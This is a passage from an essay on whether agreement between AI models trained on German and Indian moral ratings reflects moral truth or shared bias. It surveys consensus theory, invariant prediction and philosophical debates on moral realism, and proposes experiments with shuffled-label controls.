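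With two panels from one pool, the probability of two endorsements is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208 if V is correct and 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 if it isn't. That favours V by 26 to 1, about twice as strongly as one endorsement from each of two different pools. Repetition is stronger evidence here because an unreliable pool would rarely endorse V twice by chance, so two endorsements suggest that the pool is reliable.

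François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often systematically biased. If an unreliable pool that endorses V once will always endorse it, a second panel from the same pool adds no evidence. Agreement between different pools is then the stronger evidence, by 12.25 to 3.5. But in Claveau's model, making partly dependent sources more independent doesn't always strengthen the confirmation.

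| How unreliable pools behave | Two panels from one pool | Two pools |
|---|---|---|
| They answer by chance | 26 to 1 | 12.25 to 1 |
| Each has its own fixed bias | 3.5 to 1 | 12.25 to 1 |
| All have the same fixed bias | 3.5 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

A fixed bias is the more realistic assumption for moral ratings. If German raters are too lenient towards daughters this month, a new German panel will probably be too lenient next month, so the company should spend its money on a different pool. The exception is the last row of the table, where the pools are either all reliable or all biased in the same way, so a second pool is worth no more than a second panel from the first. Even fifty pools would favour V by only 3.5 to 1.

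### Recovering an answer key from agreement

So far we have had to assume how reliable each pool is, but anthropologists have a method for estimating reliability from the answers alone. A researcher who asks villagers about plants or diseases often knows neither the right answers nor who the experts are. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to work out both at once, on the principle that people who know a subject agree with one another more than people who are guessing do.

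Their theory makes three assumptions. Each question has one correct answer that applies to everyone. People answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same answers or happen to guess alike. And each person *i* has a competence *Dᵢ*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any of the questions. Someone who doesn't know picks one of the *L* options at random. The probability that persons *i* and *j* give the same answer is then

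P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

The first term covers questions that both people know, and the second covers matches due to guessing. Rearranging the formula gives the product of the two competences in terms of *M*, the proportion of questions on which the two people match:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1).

One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three people form three pairs, enough to solve for all three competences. Suppose models trained on German, Indian and Brazilian ratings answer a set of yes-or-no questions. The German and Indian models match on 78% of them, the German and Brazilian on 70%, and the Indian and Brazilian on 67.5%. The products of each pair's competences are therefore 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. This makes the German model's competence √(0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35) = 0.8, the Indian model's 0.7 and the Brazilian model's 0.5.

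The second step uses Bayes' rule to infer the answers, giving more weight to more competent people. Romney and colleagues give an example of two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.2, who answer a true-or-false question correctly 90% and 60% of the time once lucky guesses are included. If both say "true", the probability that the answer is "true" is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or 93%. If the more competent person says "true" and the other says "false", the probability that the answer is "true" is 86%.

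The method can work well. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, a 40-question general knowledge test, then estimated each student's competence without using the answer key. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, adjusted for guessing. The method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. With only four students, two strong and two weak, it recovered 37.

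It also includes a check on its assumptions. If shared knowledge is the only thing that makes people agree, one competence score per person should be enough to reproduce the whole table of matches. Factor analysis tests this with eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each factor explains. The first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and everyone should have a positive score on the first factor. The students' answers passed this check, with eigenvalues of 13.95 and 2.71.

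Romney and colleagues also analysed answers from people in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. The first factor explained 69% of the variance in answers about which diseases are contagious, and the second explained 8%. The figures were 23% and 20% for answers about which diseases need hot or cold remedies, and about half the people had negative scores on the first factor for those questions. The researchers concluded that the townspeople shared beliefs about contagion but not about remedies. A company could use this check to find out whether its rater pools share a moral outlook before combining their answers.

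But the check can't show that the common outlook is correct. When the method used the answers of all 41 students, its one error was to mark as true the statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton. Most students had said "true", but the star was Kirk Douglas. "We can never guard against such errors completely," wrote Romney and colleagues. In Guatemala, all 24 people asked said that gastritis isn't contagious, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Doctors have since learned that a bacterium that spreads from person to person causes many cases of gastritis.

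A later guide, *Cultural consensus theory*, describes the method as estimating the "culturally appropriate or correct" answer. That answer is enough for an anthropologist who wants to know what a town believes about gastritis. But a company that wants to know whether the daughter may refuse needs "culturally appropriate" and "correct" to mean the same thing, which moral realists deny.

The method can even give the lowest score to the only pool that is right. Suppose five copies answer 100 yes-or-no moral questions. All five get 80 right, but on the other 20, four share a bias and give the same wrong answer. Those four match one another on every question, so the product of any two of their competences is 1. Each matches the fifth copy on 80 questions, so the product of their competences is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The method therefore assigns a competence of 1 to each biased copy and 0.6 to the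 copy that made no mistakes. These numbers fit the table of matches perfectly, so the check doesn't detect the error. Similarly, if enslaved people had rated answers about slavery alongside four pools of slave owners, the method would have scored the enslaved people as less competent.

The theory assumes that competence can't be negative, so it can't represent people who are confident in a wrong answer. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that such people can seriously distort the results. A moral bias shared by all the pools distorts the results in the same way, but with no raters who disagree with it.

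### Rater pools as environments

Machine learning researchers use another method, which is to look for relationships that stay the same when circumstances change. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that this stability is a better sign of truth than the probability a language model assigns to a statement. If someone filled the training text with claims that Berlin is the capital of France, the model would assign them a high probability, but newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers would still contradict them. Lopez-Paz draws on a later book by Nozick, *Invariances* (2001), which argues that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all "admissible transformations". If changing the raters is such a transformation, a verdict that stays the same when the raters change looks objective.

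Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure for finding the direct causes of something, such as a rater's verdict. The researcher collects data in several environments and lists possible causes. The researcher then tests every possible set of these factors to see whether the verdict depends on them in the same way in every environment. The procedure reports only the factors that appear in every set that passes. If its assumptions hold and the tests use a 5% significance level, the chance of reporting any false cause is at most 5%. In simulations it kept to this limit, while every other method tested had error rates of 40% or more in some scenarios.

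Suppose raters judge many cases like the daughter's. In one batch, fathers in great need usually have long descriptions, and in another they usually have short ones. Long descriptions go with stricter verdicts on the daughter in the first batch and more lenient verdicts in the second, so length on its own fails the test. The father's need has the same effect in both batches, so it passes. The procedure shows that raters respond to need and not to length.

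Rater pools are awkward environments for this procedure, which allows environments to change the possible causes but not to directly affect the outcome being explained. Replacing German raters with Indian ones changes how a case leads to a verdict. If the two pools weigh need differently, probably no set of factors will pass, and the procedure will identify no causes. If they judge the same cases in exactly the same way, the two environments are identical, so even the empty set passes and the procedure again identifies no causes.

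The procedure can find causes of the verdicts if the pools judge different mixtures of cases by the same standards. Suppose German and Indian raters both give kinship more weight than it deserves. Kinship affects verdicts equally in both pools, so the procedure can correctly identify it as a cause. But the data contain only what raters approve of, so the procedure can't show whether kinship ought to have that influence.

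Methods that train models to rely on invariant features have the same limitation. Invariant risk minimization, one of the best known, depends on misleading correlations varying between environments while the useful relationships stay the same, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a misleading feature can look invariant if the environments don't differ in the right ways. A model that learns to recognise cows from photographs taken in ten countries will still rely on grass if the cows are always standing on it. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there is no recipe for choosing the environments, and that there was little evidence that the method outperforms ordinary training.

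Peters and colleagues extend their method to cases in which something has interfered with the outcome in a few environments. The researcher sets a maximum number of such environments, and a set of factors passes if it is stable across the rest. This is sensible if an instrument failed in two of twenty experiments. But if the environments are rater pools, the two that the procedure sets aside could be the ones that don't share the others' bias.

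## Do agreement and disagreement across cultures bear on moral truth?

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that people often disagree about whether the same thing is good or bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), many modern philosophers have also used disagreement to argue against moral realism, the view that some moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks. Some philosophers infer that agreement must then count in favour of realism. Others reply that agreement is evidence for neither side, and one argues that it counts against realism.

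### Huemer's argument from moral progress

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defends the inference with evidence from history. "Liberalism" here means a broad moral outlook, on which people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong. The argument has five steps:

1. Over the centuries, societies around the world have moved towards liberal values on many separate issues, including slavery, torture, war, democracy and votes for women.
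2. Natural selection can't explain this movement, because it happened too fast.
3. Cultural causes can explain single changes, but they leave it a huge coincidence that so many changes went the same way in so many places.
4. If liberal values are correct, and people have even a weak ability to recognise moral truths, we should expect such a movement.
5. The best explanation is therefore that liberal values are correct and people have gradually come to see this.

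The evidence for the movement includes large changes in law, government and violence. Slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are today. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

Genes can't have changed quickly enough to produce these results. The United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s, and nobody thinks this happened because racists had begun to have fewer children. Perhaps the same genes make people illiberal when life is harsh and liberal when it is secure. Huemer replies that the most secure people of the past were aristocrats, who were usually the oppressors.

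Cultural explanations tend to cover one moral change at a time. Abraham Lincoln freed slaves partly to help the Union win the Civil War, which explains why many American slaves became free but not why other countries also abolished slavery. Industry may have made slavery less profitable, but it isn't obvious why it would also turn people against torture or in favour of women voting.

Huemer argues that people find moral truths through reformers who are slightly less biased than their neighbours. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because tolerating them would have been too great a break with the culture of the time. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could take the next step. Science developed in a similar way. Ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois told different stories about the origin of the Earth, but astronomers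 in Egypt and Japan now agree about it.

The argument's main strength is that liberal values don't look like the products of a familiar bias, and agreement is stronger evidence when no known bias would explain it. Evolution and culture would both lead us to expect people to favour their own group and admire conquest, but liberalism opposes both.

The weakest part of Huemer's argument is the link between moral truth and history. He reasons that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, that slavery is unjust, and that people tend to abolish what they consider unjust, so we could expect them to abolish slavery eventually. He doesn't claim that injustice itself causes anything. But sceptics deny that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. A defender of the old hierarchies could accept all the historical facts and describe the same history as the spread of a mistake. Huemer answers that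 mathematical facts don't cause anything either, and yet people know many of them. That shows that we can know facts that have no effects, but not that we have such knowledge in ethics, where there is nothing like a proof that both sides of a dispute would accept.

### Self-interest, empathy and trade

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that there has been a broad liberal trend, though a less even one than Huemer describes. Hopster denies that this trend would be a coincidence if there were no moral truth, because the issues involved were connected. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to one encouraged opposition to the other, and campaigners for racial and sexual equality in the United States borrowed each other's language of rights.

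Countries influenced one another too. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired many others. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 after negotiations between governments, so the countries that voted for it did not reach their views independently. Counting the countries that now condemn slavery raises the same problem that Galton raised about marriage customs, which is that the cases may not be independent.

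Societies also came to resemble one another in wealth, technology, education and trade, and similar conditions create similar problems. People of different ethnic groups who must work and trade together need rules they can all accept. The two world wars, especially Europe's experience of Nazi rule, gave many countries the same reasons to want protection from violent and racist governments.

The timing of abolition is Hopster's best evidence. People had argued that slavery was wrong long before most countries abolished it. If they had already recognised the moral truth, the long delay needs explaining. Hopster cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants, who found that abolitionist campaigns succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. A realist could reply that slave owners had a strong motive not to see the injustice, and that wage labour weakened this motive. This is plausible,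 but it means that both sides explain abolition in nearly the same way, except that the realist adds that the new opinion was true.

It is harder to explain why people's reasoning led in a liberal direction. Suppose someone who respects members of their own tribe comes to respect outsiders too, because they see no morally relevant difference between them. Huemer thinks that judgment could only come from a moral intuition. Hopster appeals instead to the desire for consistency. A person who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat can feel pressure to treat like cases alike. But as Hopster recognises, this person could also become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable, so while consistency explains why people change their minds, something else has to explain the direction of the change.

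In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) proposes two forces that could explain the direction of moral change. The first is self-interest. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or enslaved, so when a majority gains power it usually demands better treatment for itself. The second is empathy, which grows as societies become safer and people no longer have to treat strangers as threats. Cofnas argues that neither force depends on there being any moral truth.

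On this account, part of the liberal trend is a return to a much older equality among men. In every society of nomadic foragers that anthropologists have observed, adult men refuse to take direct orders from one another, and everyone shares the meat of large animals. Our ancestors probably lived like this until farming allowed larger populations, with rulers and armies that could overwhelm their neighbours. People would then have preferred equality among men for selfish reasons, whenever they could enforce it. Foragers rarely extended it to other tribes, with whom they were often at war.

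Some of Huemer's evidence also concerns behaviour rather than belief. The murder rate in the United States has fallen by about half since the 1990s. Americans disapproved of murder just as much in 1990, but the police and other social controls have since improved. Similarly, a warrior of the Yanomamö, a notoriously violent people of the Amazon, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but couldn't trust their enemies to stop. He already thought war was bad, but he needed someone to enforce a peace.

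If people mainly demand good treatment for themselves, liberal values should spread fastest to groups that can make demands. That prediction fits the treatment of foreigners. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, yet in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought it spent too much and only 6% thought it spent too little. The prediction doesn't fit the growing concern for animals, which can't protest or vote, so Cofnas has to appeal to empathy to explain it.

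A realist can object that empathy is how we perceive moral truth, so someone who feels a slave's suffering may be seeing what is wrong with slavery. Cofnas replies that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors care for relatives and cooperate with people who would return the favour. An evolutionary origin isn't enough to discredit a faculty, since eyesight evolved too. But eyesight helped our ancestors because it was accurate, and realists have yet to show the same for empathy. Cofnas concludes that convergence favours neither side if both would have predicted it, and doesn't claim to have refuted realism.

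### A realism based on people's interests

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of this history but draws a different conclusion. Cofnas's explanation undermines the argument for a realism like Huemer's, which holds that moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants. But some philosophers, following Thomas Hobbes, hold that moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends, including ends that come from sympathy for others. If they are right, pursuing self-interest can lead people towards moral truth, and Cofnas has described how it did.

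David Gauthier's theory is an example. People compete for scarce goods, and trade makes more goods available but also creates costs, such as pollution, that fall on others. According to Gauthier, a rational person will want an agreement about sharing these costs, and can expect others to accept it freely only if it treats each of them fairly. Arvan adds that oppression is also risky for oppressors, because their victims tend to revolt eventually. Different versions of the view predict different paths to liberal values, so historians could in principle test them.

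This view is realist in a weaker sense than the one this debate began with, because it makes what is right depend on what people want. Many philosophers would say it describes prudence rather than morality. Arvan thinks we should be willing to revise our concept of morality. The view also has trouble with people who gain from injustice all their lives, such as slaveholders who died rich and safe. Arvan concedes that such cases raise the question of whether moral requirements apply to everyone in all circumstances. People who can neither bargain nor revolt are another difficulty. If the father is too frail to offer his daughter anything, it isn't clear what she would owe him beyond what her own affection and other people's expectations give her reason to provide.

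Arvan argues that each time societies become more liberal in the way a theory predicts, the theory gains support, just as observations confirm the law of gravity. But an antirealist who accepts Cofnas's history predicts the same behaviour. The observations can confirm that people tend to find arrangements that serve their interests, but they can confirm that those arrangements are morally correct only if we already accept that morality consists in serving people's interests.

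### Can agreement count against realism?

Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, reverses the usual argument from disagreement and argues that because people agree so much about morality, there are probably no moral facts independent of our minds. If there were, we would expect a great deal of moral disagreement, because independent facts are usually hard to discover. Sauer writes that finding them "requires often painstaking inquiry and methodical reasoning" (quoted in Singh 2020, *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*). Untrained people get inertia, natural selection and international trade wrong. Yet people with no training in ethics, in societies that had little contact, approve of helping relatives and returning favours.

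The blog post *the argument from agreement* (2020) disputes the comparison with science on the grounds that most scientific truths are unsurprising, such as that mugs don't fall through desks and that grass reflects green light. Scientists argue about difficult questions but agree about an enormous number of easy ones, or they could never agree on what happened in an experiment. Some moral truths might be easy in the same way, in which case a realist should expect everyone to agree that it is wrong to torture people for fun.

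This reply narrows the argument but does not refute it. If a whole class gives the same answer to a hard exam question without working it out, a teacher will suspect that the students had a common source. People in most of the places studied rank their obligations to family above those to strangers, and few of them have worked out why, or by how much. Whether their agreement is suspicious depends on how easy the question is, and people who find the answer obvious are badly placed to judge that.

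The post's more basic objection is that realism is a claim about whether moral facts exist, and by itself predicts neither agreement nor dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the argument from disagreement, which needs a further premise about how well people can discover the moral facts. Realists could say that nobody can discover them, but few want to defend moral truths that are of no use to anyone. In Bayesian terms, we can't say how probable agreement is under realism without saying how hard the moral facts are to discover.

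| If independent moral facts are | We should expect | What agreement would then suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | Agreement from early on, in most places | Some support for realism, unless a shared bias would produce it too |
| Hard to recognise, but discoverable | Long disputes, then agreement after much inquiry | Support for realism if it came late and through inquiry, but suspicion if it came early and without any |
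| Impossible to recognise | No particular pattern | Nothing about whether the facts exist |

Huemer and Sauer both assume that moral facts would be hard to recognise but discoverable. They reach opposite conclusions because Huemer looks at agreement that grew over centuries, while Sauer looks at agreement that seems to have always existed. Both could be partly right, since the long acceptance of slavery in unconnected societies looks like agreement without inquiry, and the later rejection of slavery at least involved much argument.

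Singh applies Sauer's reasoning to moral philosophers, who have inquired carefully for centuries and still disagree. In an international survey of 1,972 philosophers, 25.9% favoured theories based on duties, 23.6% on consequences and 18.2% on virtues, while 32.3% gave another answer. If objective fields are difficult and full of dispute, this disagreement supports realism. But Brian Leiter, following Nietzsche, treats it as evidence that there are no moral facts. Singh concludes that disagreement among experts can't be evidence for either side.

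That goes too far, because the two readings make different assumptions about how quickly competent inquirers would find moral facts, and someone with good reason to accept one of these assumptions could still learn something from the disagreement. Singh is more persuasive about the problems with Leiter's reading. In the same survey, only 14 of 30 major philosophical questions had an answer that at least half the respondents favoured. If lasting disagreement among experts showed that a question has no true answer, the question of whether moral facts exist would have no true answer, and antirealism wouldn't be true either.

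### When different verdicts can both be right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that disagreement undermines moral knowledge. The argument relies on safety, the condition that a known belief could not easily have been false. If other people used the same method as you and reached the opposite answer, you could easily have reached it too, so you don't know that your answer is right even if it is. This works only if the others used the same method on the same question. Realists have several explanations of disagreement in which people used different methods or answered different questions.

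The simplest explanation for moral disagreement across cultures is that circumstances differ. Suppose adult children must make sure that a parent's basic needs are met if they can afford to and nobody else will. Where the state pays a pension large enough to live on, it meets many of those needs, so a daughter may refuse to house her father. Where there is no pension and he has nowhere else to go, she may not refuse. Both verdicts are correct and follow from the same principle. A model that gave the same answer in both cases would get one of them wrong, however many rater pools agreed with it.

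Whether circumstances explain a real disagreement is a factual question. These invented figures show how raters might answer if a company described the father in different ways.

| What the raters read about the father | Germans who say she may refuse | Indians who say she may refuse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about his means | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| He has a good pension and a flat near his friends | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
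| He has no pension and nowhere else to go | 35% | 20% | 15 points |

In this example, the raters' different assumptions about the father account for 35 of the original 50 points, and the other 15 need another explanation. The result could have been quite different if Indian raters thought that a child owes a parent a shared life as well as financial security. A pension pays for food and rent but doesn't provide company or help with bathing, so it would hardly have changed their verdict, and the two pools would have disagreed about the principle.

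Raters can also hold different beliefs about facts the question leaves out. One may think old people who live alone decline quickly, and another that they do better near their friends than in a crowded flat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. In such disputes at most one side has the facts right, but the mistake is factual rather than moral, and better information could remove it.

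Bias is the explanation of moral disagreement that realists most need, but also the one they find hardest to prove. Someone who expects to depend on their children in old age benefits from a strict rule about caring for parents, while someone with a spare room and an ailing parent benefits from a lenient one. Such self-interest may be why people argue more about ethics than about chemistry. But each side can accuse the other of bias, so the accusation carries little weight without independent evidence, such as a finding that raters with nothing at stake agree with one pool. Hopster similarly objects that calling the Nazis extremely biased explains very little about why Germany changed when it did.

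Some moral disagreements may remain even when both sides agree on the facts and neither is biased. Psychologists have found that white people in the American South accept violence in response to an insult more than white people in the North do. They traced the difference to settlers from herding regions, where a man who seemed ready to fight was less likely to lose his cattle. The philosopher John Doris and colleagues argue that the two sides don't seem to differ about the facts and that neither shows an obvious bias. Realists can reply that neither side has thought carefully enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that philosophers disagree about what would count as enough.

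Even a disagreement that could never be settled would not refute realism. Enoch notes in *how is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that realists claim only that some moral truths are objective, so they can allow that some questions have no objective answer. The daughter's case could be one of those questions.

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong argues that moralities exist to help people cooperate and to help individuals lead worthwhile lives. Human nature limits which sets of rules can do both, so many possible moralities are inadequate. Any adequate morality has to require people to return help they have received, for example. But more than one morality can be adequate. One might put relationships and shared life first while another puts individual rights first, and neither need be a mistaken version of the other.

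In both of these moralities, the daughter owes something to the man who raised her. The first might require her to take him in, while the second might let her pay for a room nearby. On Wong's view, German and Indian raters could know the same facts about the father, be free of bias, and give different verdicts that were each true within the raters' own morality. A verdict that she may leave him on the street would be wrong in both.

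An obvious objection is that the raters would then not be disagreeing. If "she may refuse" means only that one adequate morality permits it, an Indian rater has no reason to deny it. Relativists can answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that people also disagree when their attitudes conflict, and the two raters want the daughter to do different things. It is less clear which morality applies to an Indian daughter who lives in Berlin, or to one in Karnataka whose neighbours are divided. We can check whether circumstances explain a disagreement by changing them in the story. But no survey could show whether Wong is right, because a realist could accept the same answers and say that one of the two moralities is mistaken about ageing parents.

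### How people came to agree

A recurring question in these disputes is why people believe what they do. People can reach agreement in many ways, but Hassan (2019) argues in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that their agreement supports realism only if they heard good arguments, recognised them as good and changed their minds because of them.

Even during an argument, people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. A speaker can win with rhetoric or good looks, and listeners may give in because they are afraid to stand out. In a 1930s experiment, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light that appeared to move in a dark room. Their estimates of its movement varied widely at first but converged when they announced them in a group.

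Moral agreement can also arise without argument. A community may settle on a moral rule because having a common rule matters more than which rule it is, much as a football team needs a common colour but could choose almost any. Rulers can also give people incentives to agree. Early Islamic states taxed non-Muslims, which gave them a reason to convert, and Scandinavian nobles had political and financial reasons to become Christians. The converts' descendants grew up with the new norms and held them sincerely.

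Hassan argues that this argument does not threaten agreement in science, even though scientists are also vain, ambitious and open to pressure, because they mostly agree on what evidence would settle a dispute and science rewards people who overturn accepted views. The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a similar contrast in 1985. He thought people might come to agree about ethics as fully as about physics, but that only in physics could we explain the agreement by saying that the facts had guided them to it.

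Hassan shows that there is a gap in the inference from agreement to truth, but not that the gap can't be filled. To fill it, realists would have to find a real history in which people came to agree mainly because of arguments and facts, and little because of force, imitation or self-interest. The case of Elizabeth Freeman shows how difficult that would be. Freeman, a slave in Massachusetts, heard the state's new constitution read aloud in 1780, including its statement that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas uses the case to show that revolutions inspire other groups to pursue their own interests, and Freeman did have an interest in being free. But a person can have a selfish motive for pointing out something true. The more important question is what persuaded the people who had nothing to gain. If the court found that it couldn't answer her argument,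 that is some evidence that the argument was good. If it followed the abolitionist opinion already common in Massachusetts, we would have to ask how that opinion arose.

The same questions would arise if, in 2060, most Indians and most Germans said that the daughter may refuse. If opinion in India had changed soon after the country introduced a generous pension, everyone might have kept the same principles, and the new agreement would be no evidence of whether those principles were correct. If opinion had changed only among adults with ageing parents to house, self-interest would be the more likely cause. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the change had begun before the pension, after a long public argument in which old people had their say, and if many of those who stood to lose from the change had been persuaded, though even they could share a bias with everyone else. To tell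 which of these things had happened, we would need to know who changed their minds, when and why, but a rating records only which answer a person preferred.

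## What experiment could separate tracking from shared bias?

To help explain why the German and Indian copies agree, an experiment could change one possible cause at a time and record which verdicts change with it. More ratings of the usual kind won't explain the agreement. Researchers have already tried many parts of such an experiment separately, mostly on questions with known answers.

### Choosing and writing the questions

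The company first needs moral questions that its pools answer differently. It could write several hundred yes-or-no questions and put them to samples of Germans and Indians who won't supply training ratings. A question is clearly contested if, say, at least 65% in one country answer yes and at least 65% in the other answer no. The company should also keep some questions the countries agree on, to check that each copy has learned the easy cases.

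Each question has to state the circumstances. The father might be 78 and widowed, with no pension, no savings and no public home that has a place for him. His daughter might have a spare room, a full-time job and no siblings. A partner question changes one fact that both pools consider important, such as by giving him a good pension and a flat. Two copies that answered "no" to everything would agree on both questions, but their unchanged answer would show that they weren't judging the case.

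The company must then keep the test questions out of training. With enough training, a model can reproduce almost any answers, so on the training questions each copy would repeat its own raters' answers, and the results would seem to support mirroring. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) points out that a model that simply fits unlimited flawed labels should imitate the labeller perfectly. If a test question is about housing a parent, the copies can learn from cases about aunts and brothers but shouldn't see any about that, because changing "father" to "mother" doesn't make a question new.

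### Changing only the raters

The copies should share a base model and a training method and differ only in who rated the responses. All the raters should judge the same responses, as in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. The responses to each prompt must include both verdicts and be equally well written, so that raters choose between verdicts rather than styles.

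Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, showed how easily ratings can fail to have any effect. They trained Llama models on two popular preference datasets, and the models' stances on topics such as abortion and immigration hardly changed. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses differed in style but not stance. The researchers therefore had another model write 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained one version of a Llama model to prefer the supporting responses and another the opposing ones.

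The result depended on the training method. With PPO, a common method that uses a reward model, the probability of a response that supported immigration didn't change in one version and fell by 2 percentage points in the other. The two versions would have looked invariant, although they were trained on opposite labels. With DPO, the probability rose by 53 points when the labels favoured support. When the labels favoured opposition, the model shifted towards opposition, but it didn't become the model's main stance.

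The company should therefore test its method on deliberately reversed labels before it hires any raters. If opposite labels produce the same verdicts, agreement between the German and Indian copies will be uninformative. The company should also train each copy to imitate its own pool's preferred responses before the preference training, as Dey and colleagues did for their five countries. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, imitation had the largest effect on the models' values. In one case it raised the probability of a neutral response about immigration by 38 points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training.

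### Base models trained on separate text

Even in a perfect comparison, two copies of one base model could agree because of something they both inherited from it. The company can repeat the experiment with a second base model trained on different text, then compare copies across the two. If a German copy of one model and an Indian copy of the other still agree, a quirk of one base model is less likely to explain the agreement.

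Such models exist. The Goldfish family has comparable models for 350 languages, each trained on text in only one. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text written before 1913. Arguments first made after that year can't explain its verdicts, though modern models may have trained on many of the same older books. The company would have to explain modern pensions and care homes in the question.

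Training two models on separate text doesn't make them fully independent, however. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared how Goldfish models internally represent the same sentences in different languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.76 across 36 pairs of languages. It fell to 0.18 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched in meaning. The researchers also took an English model's internal state while it was completing a sentence about a country's capital, rotated it mathematically and inserted it into a German model, which in most cases then gave the English model's answer.

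Zhou and colleagues attribute the similarity to the structure of language and the information that text carries. People everywhere write about parents, illness and debts, so models trained on unconnected libraries may still form similar concepts of them. Similar concepts could help the models find the right answer, but they could equally give the models the same human prejudice.

Small models are also poor subjects for a moral test. The largest Goldfish models have only 125 million parameters, and the single-language models in *BabyBabelLM* (2025) scored near chance on a reading comprehension test. If two models can't follow a story about a father and daughter, they may agree or disagree about it at random. For now, the company would probably have to choose between capable base models trained on overlapping text and weak ones trained on separate text.

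### Shuffling the ratings

The first control removes the difference between the pools. The company combines the German and Indian ratings, randomly splits them into two equal sets and trains a copy on each. These mixed copies show how often two copies agree when both learn from the same blend of raters. If the German and Indian copies agree just as often, separating the ratings by country did not affect agreement.

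That result could mean that both pools taught their copies the same thing, or that neither taught them anything about the test questions. To find out which, the company can also train "scrambled" copies on the same pairs of responses, with the raters' choice reversed in a random half of the pairs. The ratings then no longer show which response people prefer. If the German and Indian copies give the same verdicts as the scrambled ones, the raters did not cause the agreement.

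The company should check whether the copies trained on real ratings reach different verdicts from those trained on scrambled ratings, as well as comparing rates of agreement. Two copies trained on scrambled ratings will usually agree with each other because both have stayed close to the base model.

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) shows one way to build such controls. Its control versions had the same prompts, number of examples, data order and amount of training as the real version, and differed only in their labels. The strictest control made exactly half of the labels differ from the originals, so that chance couldn't leave too many intact.

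Measuring the result of a shuffle is also better than assuming it. *Style over Substance* (2026) tested how well a simple program could predict which of two descriptions people preferred, given only the source of each. The program scored 65.5 on the real data and averaged 47.3 over five random shuffles. The researchers call the lower figure an "empirical label-blind floor", as distinct from theoretical chance. For moral verdicts, the corresponding figure could be very high, because two copies of one base model may agree on most questions before they learn anything.

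### Questions with known answers

The second control uses factual questions with known answers, because if the method can't detect tracking on those, we shouldn't trust it on questions whose answers we don't know. The company needs facts that its pools get wrong in different ways, and surveys of scientific knowledge supply some. These figures come from the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018), and the European sample includes Germany.

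| Statement | Correct in the EU (2005) | Correct in India (2004) | If copies track | If copies mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The continents have been moving for millions of years (true) | 87% | 32% | Both say true | They may disagree |
| Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria (false) | 46% | 39% | Both say false | Both may say true |

The surveys are old, and people who didn't answer correctly may have said they didn't know, so the company would have to ask its own raters. It would then train copies on each pool's ratings of other scientific answers and test them on these statements. The antibiotics question is especially useful if most people in both pools get it wrong, because a copy can then be right only by contradicting most of its raters.

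*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports a similar test with models in place of human raters. OpenAI's researchers had a small model label questions, with many mistakes, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured success as

gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the larger model when it learns from correct answers. If the labeller is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. When the task was to predict which chatbot response people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

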